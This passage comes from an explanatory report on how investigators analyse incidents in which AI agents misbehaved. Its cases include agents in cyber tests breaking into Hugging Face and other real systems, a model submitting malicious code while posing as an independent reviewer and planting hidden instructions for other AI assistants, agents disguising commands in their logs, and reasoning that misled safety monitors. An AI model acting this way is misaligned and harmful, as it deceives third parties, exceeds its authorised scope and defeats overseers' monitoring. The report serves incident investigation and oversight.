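OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty exact quotations from the agents' reasoning. The report's other passages from that reasoning are paraphrases, some of them uncertain. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls.

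Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators could not read them all. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described the malicious change and its harmless-sounding label but did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators caught no analyst lying but could not rule it out. Any bias in their reports would probably have made the attackers look better, so it is unlikely to have produced the evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds.

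The alterations Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts were only small, obvious tests, and more skilful alterations would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use different logs. The possibility of undetected alterations matters little for most of the findings about motive, since hundreds of transcripts and tens of thousands of messages support the same general account, but it would matter more if someone had to prove what a single agent did at a particular moment.

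### How the attack could be both unintended and deliberate

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. This is consistent with the evidence that agents recognised the attack as off limits and joined anyway, because OpenAI's staff can truthfully deny that they wanted the attack even if the agents chose it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the AI as "a little too success-oriented" and willing to take actions its creators did not intend. In the terms used for the pump sale, the harm was emergent, and many of the agents had agent-level intention.

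"Byproduct" is a less accurate description than "unintended". Most of the agents would probably have had much less reason to break in if they were going to get the scoring details anyway. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, they therefore intended to get those details, and they broke in to do so. The harm to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, looks much more like a side effect, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents wanted it.

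The agents misunderstood the scoring and were wrong about whether breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but that does not make the break-in accidental. Many knew whose servers they were using and that they had no permission. The car that misread speed signs, by contrast, was trying to obey the limit. The case for agent-level intention is weaker for agents that joined because another agent told them to, or that were only exploring.

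### Unsolvable tasks and rewarded cheating

The agents that used the message board usually had tasks they could not solve. Many of these tasks were flawed, because the specified weakness offered no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks have this flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

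A person given an impossible task would probably report the problem or give up rather than attack anyone. OpenAI traced the agents' persistence partly to their training, in which some cheating had earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that both cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common over the runs that produced the main model.

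The message board had a similar history. In May 2026 an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in shared software asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents discovered such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI believes that training the models to collaborate through an official tool had made them more likely to look for unofficial ways to collaborate. Over one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

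Only OpenAI has given this account, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It is believable partly because it does not flatter the company. It also shows why the harm was emergent and not accidental, although several accidents contributed to it. Fixing the broken tasks and the weak barriers around the test would have prevented this attack. But the agents had learned to respond to an obstacle by looking for a way round it, and they could do the same when another task was too hard.

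### Warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen

Nobody ordered the attack, but OpenAI staff knew of problems during the tests. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using shared software as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused the software to fail, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They shut the software down, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

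OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the board's significance. It also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about cheating.

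None of this suggests purpose or knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense. Recklessness would depend on what particular people realised. Someone who restarted the tests after the July failure knew that agents had broken out of bounds inside OpenAI, but may not have considered that they could attack another company. There had been hints that they could. In May, agents in training had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and around the same time an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access. Recklessness would be easier to argue if one person had known all of this before the restart than if several teams had each known part of it.

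No one can answer this question from the agents' transcripts, and the outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's response. Emails and meeting notes from late June and early July would be the most useful evidence. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked the company for more details in August and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Schneier on Security compares the attack to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and describes the worm as another experiment that escaped the lab. But Robert Morris released his worm deliberately, even if he did not expect the damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

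### A false name on the message board

The agents also had to judge one another's intentions. Early on 13 July, one of them announced that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, which set off an action it had not meant to cause. A different agent worried that someone might be impersonating agents maliciously, since anyone could post on the board under any name. No one could tell from the message alone which explanation was right.

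Some agents then began signing their messages. Each published a key and attached to its messages a code that only the holder of the matching secret key could have produced. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature would have exposed the false name, but it could not have shown whether the sender was confused or hostile. The investigators had the sender's admission, and with its transcript they could have checked what it was trying to do when it posted. The scheme also relied on agents to check the signatures, and at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

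Another agent found that something it was about to run had changed, although it had asked everyone not to touch it. It concluded that whoever changed it was either reckless or malicious. It does not seem to have considered that the other agent might have missed the request among the tens of thousands of messages on the board.

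## Whether agents in a UK government test knew their targets were real

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew whose servers they were breaking into. Later that month, in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent attacked a software project and described the people behind it as "personas" in the exercise, though they were real people with no connection to the test. If the agent believed this description, it attacked deliberately but didn't realize that its victims were real.

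AISI measures what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where an agent had to find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. Staff also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July a security alert led them to an agent targeting a real project, and they stopped every run within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

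| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### A bug fix with a false reviewer

Most of these actions took place in one run of Mythos 5 that lasted more than 34 hours. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the run on a software blog. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the exercise. It found a matching open-source project and apparently took it for part of the challenge. It then offered the project a crash fix containing malicious code and, using invented names, emailed the two maintainers who decide what goes into the project.

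Someone warned publicly that the fix contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in the fix downloaded or executed anything. It then used a second account to say "I reviewed the code myself", and thanked that account for its "independent verification". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

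The agent also tried to turn other people's AI agents against their owners. It posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read it, and left a fake automated message telling the next agent that the fix had been approved. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

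An agent wrote the bug report with the hidden instructions, and neither its operator nor the maintainer wanted the attack. If the maintainer's assistant had obeyed those instructions, the maintainer's records would have shown a trusted program suddenly running malicious code, and an investigator who found the report would probably have looked for a criminal who wrote it. A prompt injection is therefore good evidence that something meant to redirect an agent, but it no longer shows that a person did.

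### Deceiving a person or a character

The evidence that the agent meant to deceive is strong. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post the second account's review a few minutes after its own denial so that the review would look independent. It controlled both accounts, so it cannot have been confused about who the reviewer was. The false reviewer could help only if the reader believed it was real, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the agent intended that false belief as a means of getting its code accepted.

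The agent would still have been deceiving the maintainer even if it thought the maintainer was fictional, just as a poker player can bluff against a computer. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and it describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The agent's conduct after the warning is weaker evidence that it thought its victims were real. An agent that believed the defenders were simulated would also have reason to deny everything and hide the traces, because malicious code is no use once the defenders have recognised it. An attempt to hide the episode from AISI's own staff would be harder to explain as part of a simulated exercise.

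### Reasons for thinking the project was part of the exercise

The model had some reason to suspect that the project was part of the challenge, since designers of hacking exercises often plant realistic details. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), examined how the model defended that suspicion. The researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real and checked its answers for 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid.

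In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution. In 21 per cent, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. It sometimes also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

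All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task influences a model's conclusions. The one-sidedness alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so the conclusion was false, and bad arguments are more likely to lead to a false conclusion than a true one. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them.

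### Correcting the agent's notes

During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary, which it then uses as notes. To test whether Mythos 5's view of the maintainer affected what it did, Järviniemi and colleagues edited these notes and restarted the agent from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. A simulator supplied the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

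After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every rerun, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 reruns.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour, so the result depends partly on the question's wording. A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't prove that the model was considering the same fact while it was working.

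The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step of the 25 reruns with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it called the maintainer simulated. They asked another model, Opus 5, whether anything the agent had seen since justified the change. The new evidence pointed away from a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 reruns, and towards a connection in only one. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the bad arguments, because the agent's stated view moved against the facts.

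The reruns were also hard to interpret, because an agent that called its surroundings simulated was now correct. Mythos 5 considered whether its results were simulated in only 9 per cent of these reruns, so suspecting a simulation probably does not explain its behaviour. That explanation is harder to rule out for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, which declared its results fabricated in 89 per cent of a separate set of simulated tests. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), it often reasoned about the limits of its task and attacked outside them anyway. It may have thought that nobody could be hurt, but it had much less reason to think that the attack was allowed.

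In August, AISI could not be certain when the agent in the original run had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how strongly it had believed that it was in a fictional test. It called the evidence a "mixed picture". The later experiments make an innocent mistake less likely, but they cannot show what the agent believed when it wrote to the maintainers. It may have believed something that suited its plan on weak evidence, rather than knowing it was false.

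### A deliberate act with an accidental victim

Suppose a company hires someone to test its security by breaking into its office. The tester misreads the address, goes to the building next door, lies to the guard and forces a lock. The tester lied and broke in deliberately but harmed the neighbour by accident, because they thought this was the office they had permission to break into. Lawyers call this kind of error a mistake of fact.

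Such a mistake explains the harm only if correcting it would have changed what the tester did. If the tester agrees that it is the wrong building and carries on, the mistake explains very little. The car that misread speed signs would have slowed down with a better camera, but Mythos 5 continued its attack after the researchers had corrected its notes.

The maintainer was still an accidental victim in one respect, because the agent wanted the hidden data and targeted this person only because they owned a project that matched its search. The harm it risked was emergent, since it came from the way the agent pursued difficult tasks and nobody at AISI aimed at it. The agent did intend the deception.

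### What the faulty instructions explain

AISI's choices made the attack possible. Staff allowed internet access, had no monitoring designed for real-time use, and had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that overstep limits, as the broken tasks did in OpenAI's test.

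Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the precautions, but most agents in the same conditions attacked nobody. The faulty instructions cannot explain every case, because AISI reports that in some runs an agent attacked real targets even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

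The difference between the models suggests another cause. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These figures are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In a more controlled comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning after several failed attempts at a challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1.

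Mythos 5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Several other models more often gave the limits of the task or the risk of harm as their reason. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so they may be better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

Anthropic has since identified a possible cause in the training of Mythos 5. It had prepared exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but left them out of the final version's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has found no single root cause.

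### Four mistakes in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic had already found similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems in three cases. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

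In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These agents therefore had better reason than AISI's to think that what they found was part of a simulation. Even so, they made different mistakes.

| Model | What it attacked | What it seemed to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but had agreed to take part |
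| Mythos 5 | Users of PyPI, a public library of software | The whole internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | A company whose system was near its own target on the network | It was in a sealed copy of the internet, among other contestants' targets |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A machine belonging to an outsider | The machine was part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real but wrongly believed that it had permission to attack it. Asked during the attack, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation. Anthropic then reran the attack, changing one fact at a time. The model acted against the company in 69 per cent of unchanged reruns and in 67 per cent when a record showed that the company had existed for years. When a notice on the company's system prohibited access, the rate fell to 23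 per cent, and most of those cases involved only reading pages or data. When a message from the operator forbade access, the rate fell to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore affected its behaviour, although it had barely checked that belief. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always answered that nobody had.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of these systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. In reruns of one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as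 often as before.

Telling Mythos 5 flatly that the system was live and not a replica did stop it from publishing the package by its original route. AISI, by contrast, found that 16 clarifications made no difference, but the position of the information may matter. When Anthropic reminded the model of the limits of its task immediately before it acted, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. With three steps between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40 per cent. AISI had put its clarifications in long notes, where they may have influenced the agent less than its own recent activity did.

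The internal research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down. It tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was not, and broke into a company's system. It later recognised the company's name and stopped. Anthropic at first saw this as encouraging, but when it reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. So a single transcript can make a rare decision look like a consistent tendency. When Anthropic gave the same model a legitimate way to abandon the task soon after its target disappeared, the model used it every time.

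The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. Its reasoning never mentioned authorisation. The broken command was an accident in the ordinary sense, and repairing it might have prevented the attack, but the broken command doesn't explain why the model went on to enter an outsider's machine.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

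In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. The models had said that they were in a simulation or an authorised exercise, and Anthropic largely believed them. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

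One experiment behind the change compared Mythos 5's reasoning during the PyPI run with its judgement of the same evidence out of context. Fresh copies of the model were shown each result from the run separately and judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the model in the run had been falsely assured that there was no internet access and the fresh copies had not. But Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise, and a purely honest mistake about internet access should not produce that difference.

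The model's reasoning also misled a monitoring program. Anthropic gave the PyPI transcript to a monitor meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, and the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Investigators may therefore want to assess an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

Anthropic published a separate analysis of the AISI runs in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI is also giving METR the records of AISI's test. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings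 on either the four incidents or AISI's test.

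## Logs, identity records and how an investigation uses them

METR can investigate Anthropic's four incidents because Anthropic kept the transcripts and agreed to share them. The factory that overpaid for its pumps has only emails, a quotation and an order. The transcripts that would explain the price belong to the supplier, or to the AI company whose model the supplier uses. How much the factory can find out depends on what those companies recorded, how long they keep it and whether anyone can make them hand it over.

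### Which records reveal which cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's harmful act into three classes and matches each class to records. System factors, such as training data and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools), stay the same every time the agent runs. Contextual factors belong to a particular run and include the task and the material the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not imply a humanlike mind.

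| Class of cause | How it could produce the false shortage | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded claims of scarcity | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, change logs for the model and code |
| Contextual factor | The warehouse feed gave a wrong figure | Users' requests, outside material the agent read, the state and errors of its tools |
| Cognitive error | The agent misread a correct figure | Chain of thought, replies and actions |

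Chains of thought and records of actions also help with the other two classes, and causes from different classes often combine. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the lack of an effective filter was a system factor. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information what the cognitive error had been. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Its reasoning and the prompts it received would have helped to show which happened.

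AI Investigations objects that the framework does not cover goal-directed behaviour or the comparison of rival explanations. That is slightly unfair, since Ezell and colleagues count manipulating a customer as a cognitive error, but calling a sales agent's successful lie an error doesn't explain why the agent told it.

METR's proposal, published on 28 July 2026, is mainly about such explanations. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. They would ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fix dealt with the cause. They would run the models, study the training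 data, interview staff and, ideally, test what happens when the developer trains a model without parts of that data.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A 100,000-dollar overpayment for pumps is unlikely to lead anyone to retrain a model, so for most commercial disputes, the records that Ezell and colleagues list are a more realistic request.

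### Saving the session before stopping the agent

Switching off a harmful agent immediately can destroy the best evidence, because its recent messages and unfinished work may exist only in the computer's memory. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down last. The first two steps limit the damage, and suspending the agent preserves its memory so an engineer can copy it. If the engineer can't cut off the agent's access quickly, stopping the harm should still come before saving the evidence.

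The engineer should also save the full session history, because agents on long tasks replace their history with summaries. In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, deleted much of its owner's email. The owner was a director of alignment at Meta. The agent had an explicit instruction to take no action, and it ignored commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the instruction disappeared when the agent summarised its history. AI Investigations points out that this is the owner's reconstruction and that nobody else examined the evidence.

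The pump sale ended a month before anyone complained, so there is no session left to suspend. The urgent task is to stop both companies and their AI providers from deleting their records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, it normally stored nothing. The factory's first letter should therefore ask for the records to be kept before it argues about the price.

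### Two logs of one pump sale

Suppose both companies cooperate. The factory's log of the last exchange has three entries:

| Factory's clock | Entry |
|---|---|
| 11:46:05 | Sends third enquiry |
| 11:46:10 | Receives quotation: stock is short, price 600,000 dollars |
| 11:46:12 | Sends order |

The supplier's log has five:

| Supplier's clock | Entry |
|---|---|
| 11:44:32 | Receives enquiry |
| 11:44:33 | Reads stock: 4,000 pumps |
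| 11:44:33 | Raises demand forecast from 3,100 to 4,400 pumps |
| 11:44:35 | Sends quotation: stock is short, price 600,000 dollars |
| 11:44:39 | Receives order |

By these clocks, the enquiry arrived 93 seconds before the factory sent it, and the quotation took 95 seconds to come back. If messages take equally long in both directions, the supplier's clock is 94 seconds slow and each message took one second. Corrected to the factory's clock, the forecast rose at 11:46:07, two seconds after the factory sent the third enquiry. An investigator who merged the two logs by their printed times would place the rise a minute and a half before that enquiry and wrongly conclude that the enquiry could not have caused it. Giving each message a unique number that both sides record would prevent this mistake.

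The sales agent read a stock figure of 4,000 and the warehouse was full, so the investigator can rule out a failed feed and a falsified stock figure as explanations for the agent's claim. A manager may still have ordered the agent to make the claim, the agent may have learned to make it, or the forecasting rule may have counted one customer's three enquiries as three sales.

The investigator should look for a direct order and also check the change history of the forecasting rule. If someone changed the rule the week before and left a note about getting better prices, the false shortage might be intended harm even if nobody told the agent to lie.

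If those records are clean, the investigator can't tell a learned lie from a bad forecast by reading the logs, because both would leave a high forecast followed by a claim of shortage. The investigator therefore reruns the agent with the forecast lowered to 900 pumps. If it claims a shortage in 88 of 100 unchanged reruns but in only 6 of 100 with the lower forecast, the forecast explains most of the claims, and the supplier can fix the problem by counting each customer once. But an agent that lied only when it had a plausible excuse would give the same result, so the investigator should also repeat the earlier test in which a contract fixes the price.

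### Checking that a rerun starts from the same place

The unchanged reruns also help check that the reconstruction is complete. If only 10 of them had produced a claim of shortage, the investigator would have had to ask whether something was missing.

A saved copy of an environment can easily omit something needed to reproduce the original run, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows. The researchers saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored each saved copy several times and let a fixed program continue from there. The simulated tools sometimes failed at random. In one version of the experiment, the restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when the tool failure rate was 5 per cent and at 20 points when it was 20 per cent. The saved copies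 omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

An investigator who only compared reruns with one another would have missed the error, because the reruns agreed perfectly. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the program's final score was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used no language model, so their experiment does not show how often such errors change what a real agent does. When a model runs on an AI company's servers, an outside investigator may be unable to reproduce a run exactly and would then have to compare rates over many runs.

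### A log that reveals later changes

Either company could edit its log before handing it over. For example, the supplier could change the stock figure from 4,000 to 40 to make a false claim look like the result of a failed feed. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from its own content and the code of the entry before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new code. The first entry has no previous code, so the rule uses 0.

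| Entry | Original figure | Code | Altered figure | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock read | 4,000 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Price quoted | 600,000 | 178 | 600,000 | 49 |
| Order accepted | 600,000 | 339 | 600,000 | 328 |

The supplier altered only the first figure, but all three codes changed. Because the supplier could recalculate the codes to make the altered log consistent, someone else has to hold a copy of the original last code. If the sales agent had included the code 339 in its confirmation of the order, the factory could later see that a log ending in 328 was not the original. With only 997 possible codes, a cheat could easily find another log that ends in 339. SHA-256 has so many possible codes that nobody is known to have a practical way of finding another log with the same last code.

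A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If a broken feed had reported 40 pumps, the chain would have protected the wrong figure just as well. The chain also cannot reveal what nobody recorded, such as a phone call in which the manager told a colleague to change the forecasting rule. For facts that matter, an investigator needs a second source that the first could not have influenced, such as a physical stock count.

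The agent may be able to falsify a log entry before the chain protects it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried out a way to run one command while their transcripts showed another. The program that writes the log should therefore run where the agent cannot reach it. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical. It also reported that month that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacking it.

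### Asking the agent why it did it

AI Investigations tells responders not to begin by asking the agent for its reasons. An agent's account can be false, as one of the paper's case files shows. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although it had been told to change nothing. It then falsely claimed that the data could not be restored, and it had also fabricated records. Anyone who relied on its account would have given up on recoverable data.

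An agent's own account of why it acted is weak evidence, even when the agent has nothing to hide. A language model asked to explain an earlier action typically writes an explanation that fits the text of the session. If the software has removed the original reasoning or replaced it with a summary, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. A leading question such as "Why did you lie about the stock?" can also prompt a confession from an agent that may only have followed a bad forecast. The question and answer then become part of the session and can influence what the agent does next.

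An investigator could test an agent's explanation by giving the same transcript to a different model, telling it that it had written the email, and asking it why. If the second model's account is equally convincing, the first probably contains no special knowledge. The agent's explanation may still be a useful lead. If the agent says that it relied on a certain file, the investigator can check whether it opened that file.

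### An agent whose operator nobody knew

Both companies in the pump sale know whom to ask for logs, but Scott Shambaugh did not. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word post attacking him and his decision. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

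Shambaugh began with the agent's public activity on GitHub. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes 59 continuous hours of activity, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The hit piece appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that pace, which is good evidence that a program carried out most of the activity. It does little to establish who wanted the piece, because a person could have typed a single instruction in the eighth hour.

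The agent's own comments did not help. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to put much weight on that comment.

Later that month the operator came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up on The Shamblog, they described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. Their messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but it kept running for six days after the post.

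The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let people or other AIs intimidate it, but also not to be an "asshole". Nothing in the file called for attacks on anyone. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator said they did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

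Shambaugh set out the possible explanations and gave odds for each:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | The pace of its activity, the style of the post, the matching personality file, the lack of further attacks | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | The operator is anonymous, kept the agent running and could have invented the file | 20% |
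| A person wrote it and posed as an agent | People often pretend to be bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | 5% |

The first explanation would make the harm emergent, and the other two would make it intended. Shambaugh divides the first into two versions. Either the operator wrote the combative lines and should have expected trouble, or the agent gradually made itself more combative by editing the file. The lines with spelling mistakes look as if a person wrote them, which somewhat supports the first version. A dated history of the file would mostly settle which version is right, and the operator's complete messages to the agent would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

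Neither is public. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to prove it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. Posting there shows that someone controls the agent now, but not that their version of what happened in February is true. Shambaugh calls the operator "unverifiable", and the AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

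The operator had also switched between AI models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even a provider that wanted to help might therefore have had records of only part of the agent's activity.

### Finding the operator through the AI provider

Shambaugh could see what the agent did but not which account was paying for its model. Each provider had account records but no easy way to tell which of its many sessions had produced the post. Chocron and colleagues propose using a "canary", a recognisable signal placed in something the agent will read, to link the agent's actions to an account.

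The simplest canary is an unusual string such as a reference code. An authorised body, perhaps the police or a website's abuse team, puts the code in a reply to the agent and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks AI providers to search their logs for the code within a narrow period around that time. The provider whose model received the message finds the session and the account behind it. In the researchers' tests, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes did not reach it because agents often strip or summarise web pages first. A code in visible text is therefore more likely to arrive than one in a hidden field.

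A canary can also be a distinctive sentence that the agent has already read. So the factory's own enquiry, with its date and order number, might be enough to find the sales agent's session a month later, if the supplier's AI company still had the log.

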